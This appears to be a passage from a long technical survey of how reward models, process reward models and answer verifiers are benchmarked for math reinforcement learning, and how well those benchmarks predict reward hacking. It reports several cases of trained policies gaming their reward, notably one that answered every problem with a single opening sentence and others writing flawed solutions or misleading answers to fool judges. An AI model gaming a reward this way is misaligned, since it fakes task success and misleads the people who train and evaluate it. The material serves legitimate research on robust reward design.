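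Some of the other templates lowered accuracy much more, though their published results combine all subjects. Encoding the prompt in a cipher reduced one model's accuracy from 92% to 28%, and inserting the chosen response before the prompt reduced another's from 87% to 44%. However, a policy in training can't change the problem it receives, so it can't exploit these weaknesses. The templates that also alter the response, which a policy does control, lowered accuracy by at most 7 points.

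Even those results provide little evidence about hacking, because the templates alter both responses in the same way, whereas a policy would exploit a change that raises the score of one response. The format swap is some evidence of such a change, since scores fell when the chosen solutions lost the box and rose when the rejected solutions gained it. A policy could therefore earn extra reward by boxing its answers, whether or not they were right.

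Kim and colleagues' study also includes three of the models in the table, or closely related ones. Internlm2-20b withstood the swap best and GRM-Llama3-8B second best, with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B well behind. Their best-of-64 accuracies on MATH500 follow the same order, but the last two differ by only one problem.

### Training for consistent scores

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and a paraphrase of it. For a response y with a human rating s and a paraphrase ỹ, the loss is

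loss = ( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

The first term rewards agreement with the human rating, and the second penalises any gap between the two scores. Wu and colleagues set α to 10. The training data came from general conversations, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote the paraphrases.

On RewardBench's reasoning section, which combines code and mathematics, the transformations lowered a standard reward model's accuracy from 86.6% to 65.9%. With the extra term, accuracy started slightly lower, at 84.9%, and fell to 69.1%. Adding the paraphrases as training data without the term gave a smaller improvement, to 67.0%. Paraphrases of conversations surprisingly helped here, but the results don't separate mathematics from code. Some of the code transformations are also quite extreme, such as labelling every line of a correct program "bad".

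Wu and colleagues then used both reward models to select the best of 64 responses and to choose responses for further training of the policy. A language-model judge preferred the results from the consistent reward model up to 59% of the time. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also generated the paraphrases, and the experiment didn't measure accuracy in mathematics. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used reWordBench to test another training method. Consistent scoring seems to help with moderate optimisation in chat, but neither paper's reWordBench results show whether it delays overoptimisation.

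### Removing or replacing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, made more drastic changes. In some tests they removed the question, replaced it with one from another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. In others they kept the question but removed the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer. They measured how much each change moved the scores of several PRMs and an outcome reward model.

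Of the three changes to the question, removing it generally affected the scores least, replacing it affected them more, and changing its numbers affected them most, especially on GSM8K. Among the cuts to the solution, leaving only the final answer had the largest effect.

Xu and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-n selection with most of these changes applied. The values below are average accuracies over four mathematics tests, recalculated from the individual results because two of the published averages for the Qwen policy don't match them.

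| What the reward model received | Qwen2.5-Math-7B policy, Skywork PRM, best of 16 | Llama-3.2-1B policy, outcome reward model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no selection) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and full solution | 67.4% | 35.2% |
| Solution without the question | 67.2% | 32.2% |
| Question and second half of the solution | 66.4% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 65.5% | 32.6% |
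| Solution with another problem's question | 64.5% | 24.0% |

Selecting solutions with the reward models still gave most of its benefit when the models were not shown the question. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is internally consistent, not whether it answers the question.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. A typical solution to the kennel problem mentions three shepherds, two bulldogs and the food each dog needs, so a reader could work out the question from the solution alone. When Xu and colleagues supplied the wrong question, selection became useless, which would be very unlikely if the reward models ignored the question.

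The result points to a possible weakness. If a policy misread the kennel problem as having one dog of each breed, it could write a flawless solution to that easier problem. A reward model that relied mainly on internal consistency would give that solution a high score.

### Finding the first wrong step

A benchmark can also test whether a PRM detects mistakes that language models make naturally. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions, written by twelve language models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked it as error-free. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts agreed, and discarded about 30%.

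In one case, the problem is to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, but then uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and gets 28 instead of 152. A PRM passes this test only if it flags the step with the false identity and none before it. Later steps don't count, because it is hard to judge whether sound algebra based on a wrong value is correct.

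A PRM's answer is the first step whose score falls below a threshold. If a is its accuracy on solutions with an error and b its accuracy on solutions without one, the benchmark reports their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A PRM that never flags anything gets every error-free solution right but has an F1 of zero. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM has accuracies of 14.0% and 41.9% on Omni-MATH, which gives an F1 of 21.0%.

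Skywork's PRM has an average F1 of 42.1% across the four collections, compared with 73.5% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Part of this gap may come from Skywork's threshold, which Zheng and colleagues chose on GSM8K, the easiest collection. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so its scores should be lower on hard problems even when every step is correct. The Qwen PRM probably also benefits from familiarity, because its training data and about two-thirds of the test solutions come from Qwen models.

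ProcessBench is still in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that the Qwen PRM has the best overall result in its comparison, ahead of the paper's own method.

*PRMBench* (2025) covers more kinds of faults, which it groups under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. It has over 6,000 problems and 80,000 step labels, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). It can therefore test a PRM on many individual steps, whereas ProcessBench tests only whether a PRM can find the first error.

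### Right answers reached by wrong steps

The annotators also found faulty steps in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A solution to the kennel problem might leave out one shepherd, add an extra 5 kilograms to the bulldogs' food, and still arrive at 147.

Step-level tests and best-of-n conflict on these solutions. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions, and only the one with the two cancelling mistakes reaches the correct answer, 147. A PRM that detects the mistakes may score that solution below one of the others and so select a wrong answer, while a PRM that misses them is more likely to select it and be marked correct.

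*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this conflict in PRMs trained on three kinds of step labels. For the first kind, a language model completed each solution eight times from a given step, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A language model judged the steps directly for the second kind, and human annotators did so for the third.

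| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy, average of seven tests | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5% |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5% |

The two measures rank the PRMs in opposite orders. This makes sense because completions show whether a solution can still reach the right answer, not whether the step is correct. But the PRMs differ by only one point in best-of-8 accuracy, and more than two-thirds of that difference comes from one test, Minerva Math. All three PRMs did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers (66.2%). The ProcessBench differences are much larger, so it is safer to conclude that best-of-8 barely distinguishes PRMs that differ greatly in how well they find mistakes.

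Zhang and colleagues also tested public PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that reach a correct answer through a wrong step. On Omni-MATH, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM found the mistake in 13.1% of these solutions and the Qwen PRM in 56.0%. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly reports that several types of PRM often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, and attributes this partly to training data with many more correct steps than wrong ones.

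The Skywork PRM is far worse than the Qwen PRM at finding mistakes, but it had a slightly lower γ in Kim and colleagues' study. This is possible because γ depends only on final answers.

### Eight alterations and two PRMs

*Reward Under Attack* tested the same two PRMs on altered solutions, then trained policies against PRMs to see whether the policies would hack the reward. It therefore provides the most direct evidence on whether such tests predict hacking.

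For the first part, GPT-4o altered solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways. Four of the changes preserve the mathematics: rephrasing a step, making it wordier, making it more concise, and reordering the text within it. The other four replace the question, change its numbers, remove it, or insert a false assumption into the solution. The paper calls the last of these hallucinated reasoning. In one example, the altered step assumes without justification that two numbers are both greater than 20.

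The table shows the average change in score, where scores run from 0 to 1:

| Alteration | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question replaced | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Hallucinated reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
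| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording changed both PRMs' scores by less than 0.1 for the vast majority of solutions. They look much less sensitive to style than the classifiers in reWordBench, though the alterations here are gentler. The researchers manually checked every pair whose score moved by more than 0.5 and removed faulty ones, which may have made the PRMs look slightly more stable than they are.

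The Qwen PRM looks much stronger on the damaging changes, but the raw drops exaggerate the difference if Skywork's scores started lower. Although the paper doesn't give the starting averages, the Qwen PRM's scores must have averaged at least 0.85 before the numbers changed, because a score can't drop by more than its starting value.

The hallucination test also suits the Qwen PRM better than Skywork's. The Qwen PRM is built to detect wrong steps, and *Reward Under Attack* takes the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution, so a single false assumption is enough to lower it. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, and the paper uses only its last step score. If the solution never uses the false assumption and still reaches the right answer, a high score from Skywork's PRM is consistent with that purpose.

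The results for replaced questions are unclear. The Qwen PRM has the larger average drop in the table, but according to the paper's text, Skywork's most common drop is about 0.8 and the Qwen PRM largely fails to detect the mismatch. A most common drop of 0.8 is hard to reconcile with Skywork's average of 0.20 and standard deviation of 0.25, so this test can't show which PRM makes better use of the question.

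*Reward Under Attack* also searched directly for added text that would inflate the scores of wrong solutions. It found that Skywork's smaller PRM was easy to fool, its larger one was much less so, and the Qwen PRM was resistant.

### What happened in training

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose policy, on problems from the 2024 AIME, using GRPO with a PRM's score as the only reward. They trained one policy against Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and another against the Qwen PRM from the earlier tests.

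When a policy was trained against Skywork's PRM, its reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while its accuracy stayed close to zero and peaked at 3–4%. The policy learned to write elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning.

The policy trained against the Qwen PRM reached a reward of 1.0 within the first 100 steps, and its accuracy fell to 0%. It had stopped attempting the problems and answered every one with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

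The tests on fixed solutions would have suggested that the Qwen PRM was harder to hack than the other PRM. It was better at finding wrong steps, reacted more strongly to hallucinated reasoning and resisted the search for text that inflates scores, yet the policy trained against it hacked the reward faster and more completely. Two PRMs are too few to establish a general pattern, but this is a clear example of a PRM that does well on such tests and still fails in training.

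The sentence contains no false statement, so a PRM that marks it as free of errors is right by ProcessBench's standards. The failure comes from using the absence of errors as a measure of success.

### How much of the reward was style?

To find out what the Skywork-trained policy had learned, the researchers took its solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. If the higher reward came from the content, rephrasing should have made little difference.

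The starting policy's solutions had an average reward of 0.246. After training the average was 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared is

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

*Reward Under Attack* attributes this 43% to style. The remaining 57% reflects whatever else raised the score and survived rephrasing, such as the choice or order of steps. It does not measure better mathematics, since accuracy hardly improved.

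The exact share is also uncertain. The paper reports no test of rephrased solutions from the starting policy, so some of the drop might have occurred without any training. GPT-4o might also have simplified the trained policy's elaborate solutions while rephrasing them.

Rephrasing lowered the score of Skywork's larger PRM by an average of only 0.02 on ordinary ProcessBench solutions, but it lowered the smaller PRM's score by 0.169 on the trained policy's solutions, about eight times as much. The difference in PRM size may explain part of this gap. But training also pushes a policy towards phrasings that the PRM overrates, and a test that rewords ordinary solutions is unlikely to include many of them.

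### How step scores become a reward

The method of combining step scores helps explain why the two policies failed differently. Suppose a PRM scores each step by how likely it is to be free of mistakes, and a policy can write any of three responses:

| Response | Step scores | Lowest | Product | Geometric mean | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, correct solution | 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
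| Complete solution with an error in the second step | 0.95, 0.10, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| A harmless opening sentence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The opening sentence wins under every rule. With the lowest score, stopping early can never reduce the reward, because for any k smaller than n

min( r₁, …, r_k ) ≥ min( r₁, …, r_n )

The same is true of the product when step scores lie between 0 and 1. An additional step can lower the score but never raise it, so a policy that often makes mistakes does best to write as few steps as possible. The policy in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that learned to write one correct step and stop exploited a similar weakness.

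A PRM that estimates the chance of success handles the opening sentence better. If the policy rarely solves AIME problems, the sentence should score near zero, because nothing in it makes a correct answer more likely. This may be why the policy trained against Skywork's PRM kept writing full solutions. But when only the last score counts, a convincing ending can make up for an earlier mistake, as in the second row. The PRM receives the earlier steps when it scores the last one, so it could still penalise the mistake. Skywork's weak results on wrong steps suggest it often wouldn't.

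Zhang and colleagues compared these rules in best-of-8. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on completions, while the lowest score and the product worked better for PRMs trained on judgments by humans or a language model. *Reward Under Attack* used the last score for Skywork and the lowest for Qwen, in line with these results, so it did not simply choose unsuitable rules. A rule that works well for selecting among complete solutions can still reward a policy for leaving solutions unfinished.

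Zhang and colleagues also found that some PRMs, including Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, give the final step the lowest score in over 40% of solutions. Even if a developer scores each solution by its lowest step score, these PRMs often behave like outcome reward models, because the step that contains the answer determines the solution's score.

A developer could easily prevent the empty sentence by giving no reward to responses without a final answer. This wouldn't stop the elaborate wrong solutions that the Skywork-trained policy wrote, because those can also state an answer. Checking the answer against a key would catch most of them, and *Reward Under Attack* recommends combining PRM scores with such a check. Its GRPO runs used PRM scores alone.

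### How far the result extends

The experiment was a poor test of whether a PRM can improve a policy, because AIME problems are extremely hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The 2024 exams have 30 problems in total, so the peak accuracy of 3–4% is about one solved problem.

This policy would have learned very little even from a perfect reward. If it solves a problem 2% of the time and GRPO draws eight solutions, the chance that at least one is correct is about 15% (1 − 0.98⁸). In the other 85% of groups, a perfect reward would be zero for every solution, and the policy would learn nothing. With a PRM, almost every update depends on small differences between wrong solutions, so the conditions strongly favoured hacking.

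The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that the PRMs ruined a competent policy, and in the Skywork run accuracy was close to zero throughout. The rise in reward matters more, because a reliable PRM would not give wrong or empty answers scores of 0.8 or 1.0, however hard the problems are.

A policy that can already solve some of its training problems may do much better. In *Math-Shepherd*, the policy that improved with a PRM's step rewards could solve more than a quarter of the MATH problems at the start, so the PRM had many correct solutions to reinforce.

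The Skywork result is also limited because the policy trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, while the tests with altered solutions used the 7-billion-parameter version. The smaller version was far easier to fool with added text, so the larger one might have resisted hacking for longer.

### The same PRM with a low γ

The Qwen PRM's collapse seems strange given its results in Kim and colleagues' study, where it had one of the lowest γ values and produced the most accurate policy after PPO.

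Best-of-n would hardly ever have exposed the PRM to the empty sentence. If one in a million of the starting policy's solutions consisted of that sentence alone, then with 1,024 solutions per problem it would appear on only about 0.1% of the problems, and the PRM's excessive score for it would have almost no effect on accuracy or γ. A policy that always writes just that sentence would be log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, from the starting policy, more than twice the largest distance Kim and colleagues measured with best-of-n.

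A KL penalty would not necessarily prevent the collapse either. Suppose every other response scores 0.3 and the sentence scores 1.0, with β at 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*. At the optimum of the training objective, the penalty allows the odds of the sentence to increase by a factor of

exp(0.7 / 0.04) ≈ 40 million

If the sentence started with a probability of one in a million, it would become about 40 times as likely as all other responses together. Kim and colleagues probably avoided this because their PPO runs applied only light optimisation pressure and their policies started out writing complete solutions to problems they could often solve. The two studies may also have combined the step scores differently during training.

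A low γ can therefore be accurate for best-of-n and still be a poor guide to longer training.

### A test for unfinished solutions

None of the eight alterations in *Reward Under Attack* would have revealed that the Qwen PRM gives full marks to an unfinished solution. A developer could have detected this by cutting each correct solution after its first sentence, a quarter of its steps and half of its steps, then combining the remaining scores using the rule planned for training. If the shortened versions score as high as the complete ones, training can teach a policy to stop early.

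Xu and colleagues ran a similar test, removing the second half of each solution. Skywork's scores changed considerably, which they present as a sign that reward models depend too much on complete reasoning. But a large drop is desirable in a reward used for training, because half a solution shouldn't get the same reward as a whole one. Xu and colleagues did not test the Qwen PRM.

This would catch one known exploit, but a policy can find others that nobody thought to test for. The elaborate solutions that Skywork's PRM overrated are harder to anticipate because they depend on that PRM's particular scoring errors. A short training run can find such solutions if it uses problems the policy can sometimes solve and someone checks the highest-scoring responses against the answer key.

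## Do the same problems arise when a verifier checks the answer?

Many developers avoid learned preference scores in mathematics. They give the policy a reward of 1 if its final answer matches a reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and the program or model that compares the answers is called a verifier. A solution to the kennel problem that ends in 147 earns 1 however untidy it is, and one that ends in 56 earns 0. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used a rule-based reward for its reasoning model R1 to prevent reward hacking.

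Model-based verifiers still matter when a correct answer can take many equivalent forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) studies problems with complex mathematical objects as answers instead of plain numbers. It compares math-verify, a widely used rule-based verifier, with 13 model-based verifiers on 168 answers, and trains policies with each type. It concludes that a strong model-based verifier is highly important when answers are hard to check.

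Developers also need a learned judge to choose among solutions to a new problem, which has no reference answer. Judging is much harder without one. Yan and colleagues found that the language model Qwen3-32B judged 95.8% of responses correctly with reference answers, but only 78.9% without them. Proofs need a learned judge too, because an invalid argument can end in a true statement.

### Why wrongly accepted answers do more damage

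A rule-based verifier applies hand-written rules to decide whether two answers are equivalent. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a correct one in an unexpected form, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that math-verify, a rule-based verifier, can also fail on non-standard formatting and on problems with several answers. A model-based verifier recognises more equivalent forms but sometimes accepts wrong answers.

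Suppose a policy gets 40% of its training problems right. A rule-based verifier rejects one in ten of its correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, so it misjudges 4% of all solutions. A model-based verifier's only mistake is accepting a peculiar wrong answer that the policy writes once in 1,000 solutions. On a benchmark built from this policy's solutions, the model-based verifier would score 99.9% and the rule-based one 96%.

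With the rule-based verifier, the policy can raise its reward only by solving more problems or by writing its answers in a form that the rules recognise. But if the model-based verifier accepts the peculiar answer for every problem, the policy can earn the full reward by always giving that answer. Its reward would rise from 40% to 100% while its accuracy fell to zero.

Training would find this answer quickly. With 1,024 problems per step and eight solutions to each, it would appear about eight times in the first step. On a problem the policy can't solve, a solution with this answer would be the only one of the eight to earn a reward, so GRPO would give it an advantage of +2.6 and the others −0.4.

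Rules that reject correct answers slow learning, but they don't give the policy a way to earn rewards without solving problems. If the rules reject every correct answer to a problem, all eight solutions score 0 and the policy learns nothing from that problem. If they reject only one form of the answer, the policy learns to avoid that form.

### Did accuracy predict the result of training?

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error and then trained policies with several verifiers. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four training datasets and had GPT-4o label each one by comparing it with the reference answer. These labels agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 1,000 responses.

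When three rule-based verifiers checked responses from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, at least 99% of the answers each one accepted were correct (precision). The simplest verifier, which mainly matches strings, accepted 86% of the correct answers on average (recall) and only 78% on the hardest dataset. The other two averaged 92–93% recall. Recall fell as the model writing the responses became stronger, so a rule-based verifier that works well early in training may reject more correct answers later.

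The researchers then combined the best-known rule-based verifier, from Hugging Face, with a language-model judge that saw only the answers the rules had rejected. They used these combinations to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on DeepScaleR, one of the four datasets. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.0 on six mathematics tests.

The table compares static results on DeepScaleR with the best checkpoint from each training run. The fourth column shows how often the judge alone accepted wrong answers designed to mislead it, averaged over six kinds of such answers.

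| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Misleading answers accepted | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 99.5% | 93.5% | – | 55.0 |
| Rules and an untrained 1.5B judge | 98.6% | 96.8% | 18% | 57.3 |
| Rules and the same judge after fine-tuning | 98.3% | 97.3% | 22% | 55.6 |
| Rules and general-verifier, a public 1.5B judge | 99.4% | 98.7% | 14% | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning the judge to verify answers improved its static results. Averaged over the four datasets, its precision on the answers the rules had rejected rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But after about 450 training steps, the policy began to exploit it. The training reward surged while the true reward fell steeply, and accuracy on the mathematics tests then collapsed. GPT-4o measured the true reward on 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. The 55.6 in the table does not reflect the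 collapse because it comes from the run's best checkpoint.

The fine-tuned judge did even worse on another dataset, Skywork-OR1, where the policy trained with it averaged 55.5, compared with 58.7 for rules alone and 60.6 for rules with general-verifier. Static accuracy therefore did not predict which verifier would train the better policy, even though the benchmark responses answered the same kinds of problems as those used in training.

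Despite the average improvement, fine-tuning raised only the judge's recall on DeepScaleR, and the combined verifier's precision fell from 98.6% to 98.3%. Wrongly accepted answers are the error that matters most for hacking, and a developer who tracked them separately would have seen no progress. However, a drop of 0.3 points is too small to predict a collapse.

### Tests with misleading answers

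Some of the model-based verifiers accepted answers with no mathematical content. In the table, the policy exploited the judge that accepted misleading answers most often. The untrained judge accepted nearly as many, but the policy trained with it never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not strong enough to find that judge's weaknesses. If they are right, a judge that is safe with one policy may fail with a stronger one.

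Larger judges accepted fewer misleading answers on average, but specialised training in mathematics seemed to make judges more vulnerable. Across all 13 kinds of misleading answer in the full test, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model accepted 1.2%, while the mathematics-trained version of the same size accepted 12.0%.

Another verifier, xVerify-3B, accepted under 1% of misleading answers. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment, and accuracy kept improving. This verifier is discriminative, meaning it gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues recommend such verifiers because they produce no written reasoning for a misleading answer to influence.

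The recommendation rests on one training run, and xVerify's training data also differed from that of the other judges. Size probably doesn't explain xVerify's resistance to misleading answers, because a version with only 0.5 billion parameters resisted them just as well. But a direct verdict doesn't guarantee safety, since a policy completely exploited the Qwen PRM in *Reward Under Attack*, which doesn't write out its reasoning either. The reference answer probably helped xVerify, which only had to compare two answers, whereas the PRM had to assess the mathematics itself.

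### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

Yan and colleagues' VerifyBench tests whether a verifier can compare a response with a reference answer. It has 1,000 questions from 41 sources, with answers split evenly between numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options and text. Just over half of the responses concern mathematics and the rest cover logic and general reasoning. Each question has one correct and one incorrect response, drawn from 22 language models, and at least two people labelled each response. The score is the share of the 2,000 responses that the verifier judges correctly.

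The best model in the published results, gpt-oss-120b, scored 95.85%, while math-verify scored 66.95%. Math-verify's low score is due as much to the range of subjects as to its weaknesses. It scored 85.6% on numerical answers but close to 50% on multiple-choice and text answers, which it was not mainly designed to check.

A harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best score was 87.9%, achieved by both gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained for verification. Because 709 of the responses are wrong, a verifier that rejected everything would score 70.9%. That is higher than the scores of several large language models, including Llama-3.3-70B (54.7%), but such a verifier would be useless in training. Accuracy on the harder set should therefore be read alongside how often a verifier accepts wrong responses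 and rejects correct ones.

Another benchmark called *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) has 3,989 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with one response to each from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The responses average about 4,500 tokens, and human experts labelled each as consistent or inconsistent with the reference answer. The verifier receives either the final answer alone or the whole response. Qwen3-14B had the highest accuracy both overall (91.1%) and in mathematics (85.4%), when it received the whole response and could write out its reasoning.

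Similar accuracies can again hide very different errors. In mathematics, xVerify-3B scored 81.2% and Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.1%. The published figures imply that QwQ-32B answered 362 of 999 mathematics questions correctly. From this, and assuming that every verdict was valid, the error rates are:

| Verifier | Accuracy | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-3B | 81.2% | 43% | 5% |
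| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.1% | 29% | 13% |

A developer worried about reward hacking would probably prefer xVerify-3B, while one who only wants to grade a finished model might prefer Qwen2.5-32B, but neither choice can be inferred from the verifiers' accuracies.

### Why the training results seem to disagree

Li and colleagues didn't train any policies with their verifiers, but Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by GRPO with five verifiers whose VerifyBench scores ranged from 61% to 95%. They then tested the policies on three sets of mathematics problems. Verifiers with high scores, such as Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b, produced larger improvements, and some with low scores may have made the policy worse.

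This result is compatible with Huang and colleagues' findings because the two studies compare verifiers in different accuracy ranges. A verifier that misjudges four answers in ten gives the policy a very poor signal, and a benchmark can easily identify it. Huang and colleagues' combined verifiers all had precision above 98% and recall above 96% on DeepScaleR. Among verifiers this accurate, resistance to rare exploits matters more than a further point of accuracy. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, RewardBench 2 likewise identified poor reward models but was less useful for choosing among good ones.

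Yan and colleagues show their training results as curves but don't report a correlation coefficient, and five verifiers would be too few to estimate one precisely. They also acknowledge that their work doesn't detect reward hacking. If a policy found an exploit later in training, the verifier's VerifyBench score would not change.

### Checking steps in olympiad solutions

Both versions of VerifyBench supply a reference answer. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether a verifier can check the steps of a solution when no such answer is available. It takes its questions from recent mathematical olympiads, favouring open-ended ones, and its solutions were written by highly capable language models. These solutions are meant to resemble the ones verifiers would have to judge in practice.

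Hard2Verify labels steps more strictly than ProcessBench, where the task is only to find the first wrong step. A step in Hard2Verify is wrong if it contains a mistake or depends on an earlier mistake. For example, if a solution to a problem about dog food in a kennel leaves out two shepherds and then correctly adds up the food for the other dogs, the addition still counts as wrong. This matches competition marking, where a solution must be correct throughout to earn full points. A verifier must therefore also track which later steps depend on a mistake.

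### Grading whole proofs

Training a proof grader requires many reliable labels, which an answer key can't provide. To get such labels, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined language models with human checks in *ProofVerifier* (previously called *Proof-RM*). They collected olympiad and university competition problems and had four language models write new proofs, rephrase reference proofs or fill in missing steps. Three models then judged each proof five times in total, and the researchers kept the proof only if all five verdicts agreed.

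People checked samples from each combination of problem source, method and proof-writing model. The researchers discarded a whole combination if the human and model verdicts differed too often. They kept 18 of the 30 combinations. Agreement in those 18 averaged 94.3%, partly because the combinations with low agreement had been discarded. The final training set has 20,904 examples, including some human-written proofs and some deliberately empty ones.

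Verifiers can all agree on a wrong verdict. *LeanPRM* (October 2026) reports that four verifiers all mislabelled the same 26 proofs in their reference runs. A vote among the four would not have corrected any of these labels.

Yang and colleagues therefore tested their graders on 238 proofs, each labelled by two people. The set included proofs on which the language models had disagreed, and 141 of the 238 were correct. The largest grader, with 32 billion parameters, judged 82.4% of the proofs correctly, compared with 72.5% before training and about 75% for GPT-5-mini. On two outside benchmarks of proof grading, OPC and ProofBench, it scored 81.3% and 69.4%.

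Even a fairly accurate grader may be risky to train against. The 8-billion-parameter grader had an overall accuracy of 76.8%, but it accepted about 43% of the faulty proofs and rejected roughly 10% of the correct ones. More than half of the faulty proofs had gaps in their logic, and a policy could probably raise its reward by writing more proofs with such gaps.

Yang and colleagues left training a proof-writing policy against their graders to future work. They did test how well graders select among 48 proofs for each of 18 problems, using human labels for all 864 proofs. The 8-billion-parameter grader selected better proofs than the same model before training and was competitive with commercial judges. But choosing the best of 48 moves the policy by at most 2.9 nats, much less than reinforcement learning often does.

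The graders also showed signs of reward hacking during their own training. Each wrote an explanation and a verdict, but its reward depended only on the verdict, which a random guess gets right about half the time. With GRPO's usual weighting, the explanations became very short or almost empty while the reward still looked good. The researchers changed the weighting and gave no reward for malformed explanations. These changes kept training stable for more than 300 steps.

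### Benchmarks that use formal proofs

A formal language such as Lean can provide more reliable labels, because a computer checks every step of a proof written in it. LeanPRM's benchmark marks an ordinary written proof as correct if a Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the two versions match. The labels therefore still depend partly on a learned model, which can make mistakes. A verifier gets credit for a proof in the benchmark only if it labels every step correctly.

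*LeanPRM* also uses the step labels to train verifiers. In one example, steps 5 and 6 of a proof are wrong and the verifier flags only step 6. It scores 1 on the correct steps and 1/2 on the wrong ones, which gives a step reward of 0.5. A verifier that gave every step the same label would score 0 on either the correct steps or the wrong ones, so it could not earn the full reward.

*FormalRewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on formal proofs. It has 250 pairs of correct and incorrect proofs, and experts designed five ways of introducing realistic errors. It found that general skill at reward modelling transferred better than specialised training in formal proof. The paper still recommends a formal check as the final test of correctness. If a developer rewarded only proofs that pass this check, a policy could not gain from a reward model's tendency to overrate invalid proofs, but it could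 still be rewarded for proving a formal statement that doesn't match the original problem.

### Which lessons carry over?

Varied wrong answers matter for verifiers as well as for reward models. When Yang and colleagues trained their smallest grader on proofs written with less varied methods, its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 69.9%. Having only 32% of the data may explain part of the drop, although they kept the number of training steps the same. Li and colleagues' VerifyBench lacks this variety because QwQ-32B wrote all its responses.

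A benchmark should also include responses from the policy the developer will train, or from one of similar strength, because rule-based verifiers reject correct answers more often when they come from stronger models. A short training run with an independent check of the highest-rewarded answers is as useful for verifiers as for reward models.

Other lessons matter less when the reward is only 0 or 1. The gap between the rewards for accepted and rejected answers is fixed, so their scores can't be too close together. If all the solutions in a GRPO group are correct and the verifier accepts them, they get the same reward and the update doesn't favour any particular layout. An unfinished solution gets no reward from a rule-based verifier because it has no answer to compare.

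Style is again a problem when a model grades a whole proof. Yang and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter grader on the 238 proofs rewritten in three other styles. Its accuracy was 76.8% on the originals, 68.5% on textbook style, 67.5% on research-article style and 58.2% on the style of mathematics forum posts. They describe the grader as robust because it still did better than before training. Some of the drop might come from mistakes introduced by rewriting, but a loss of 8 to 19 points suggests that the grader still depends heavily on how a proof is written.
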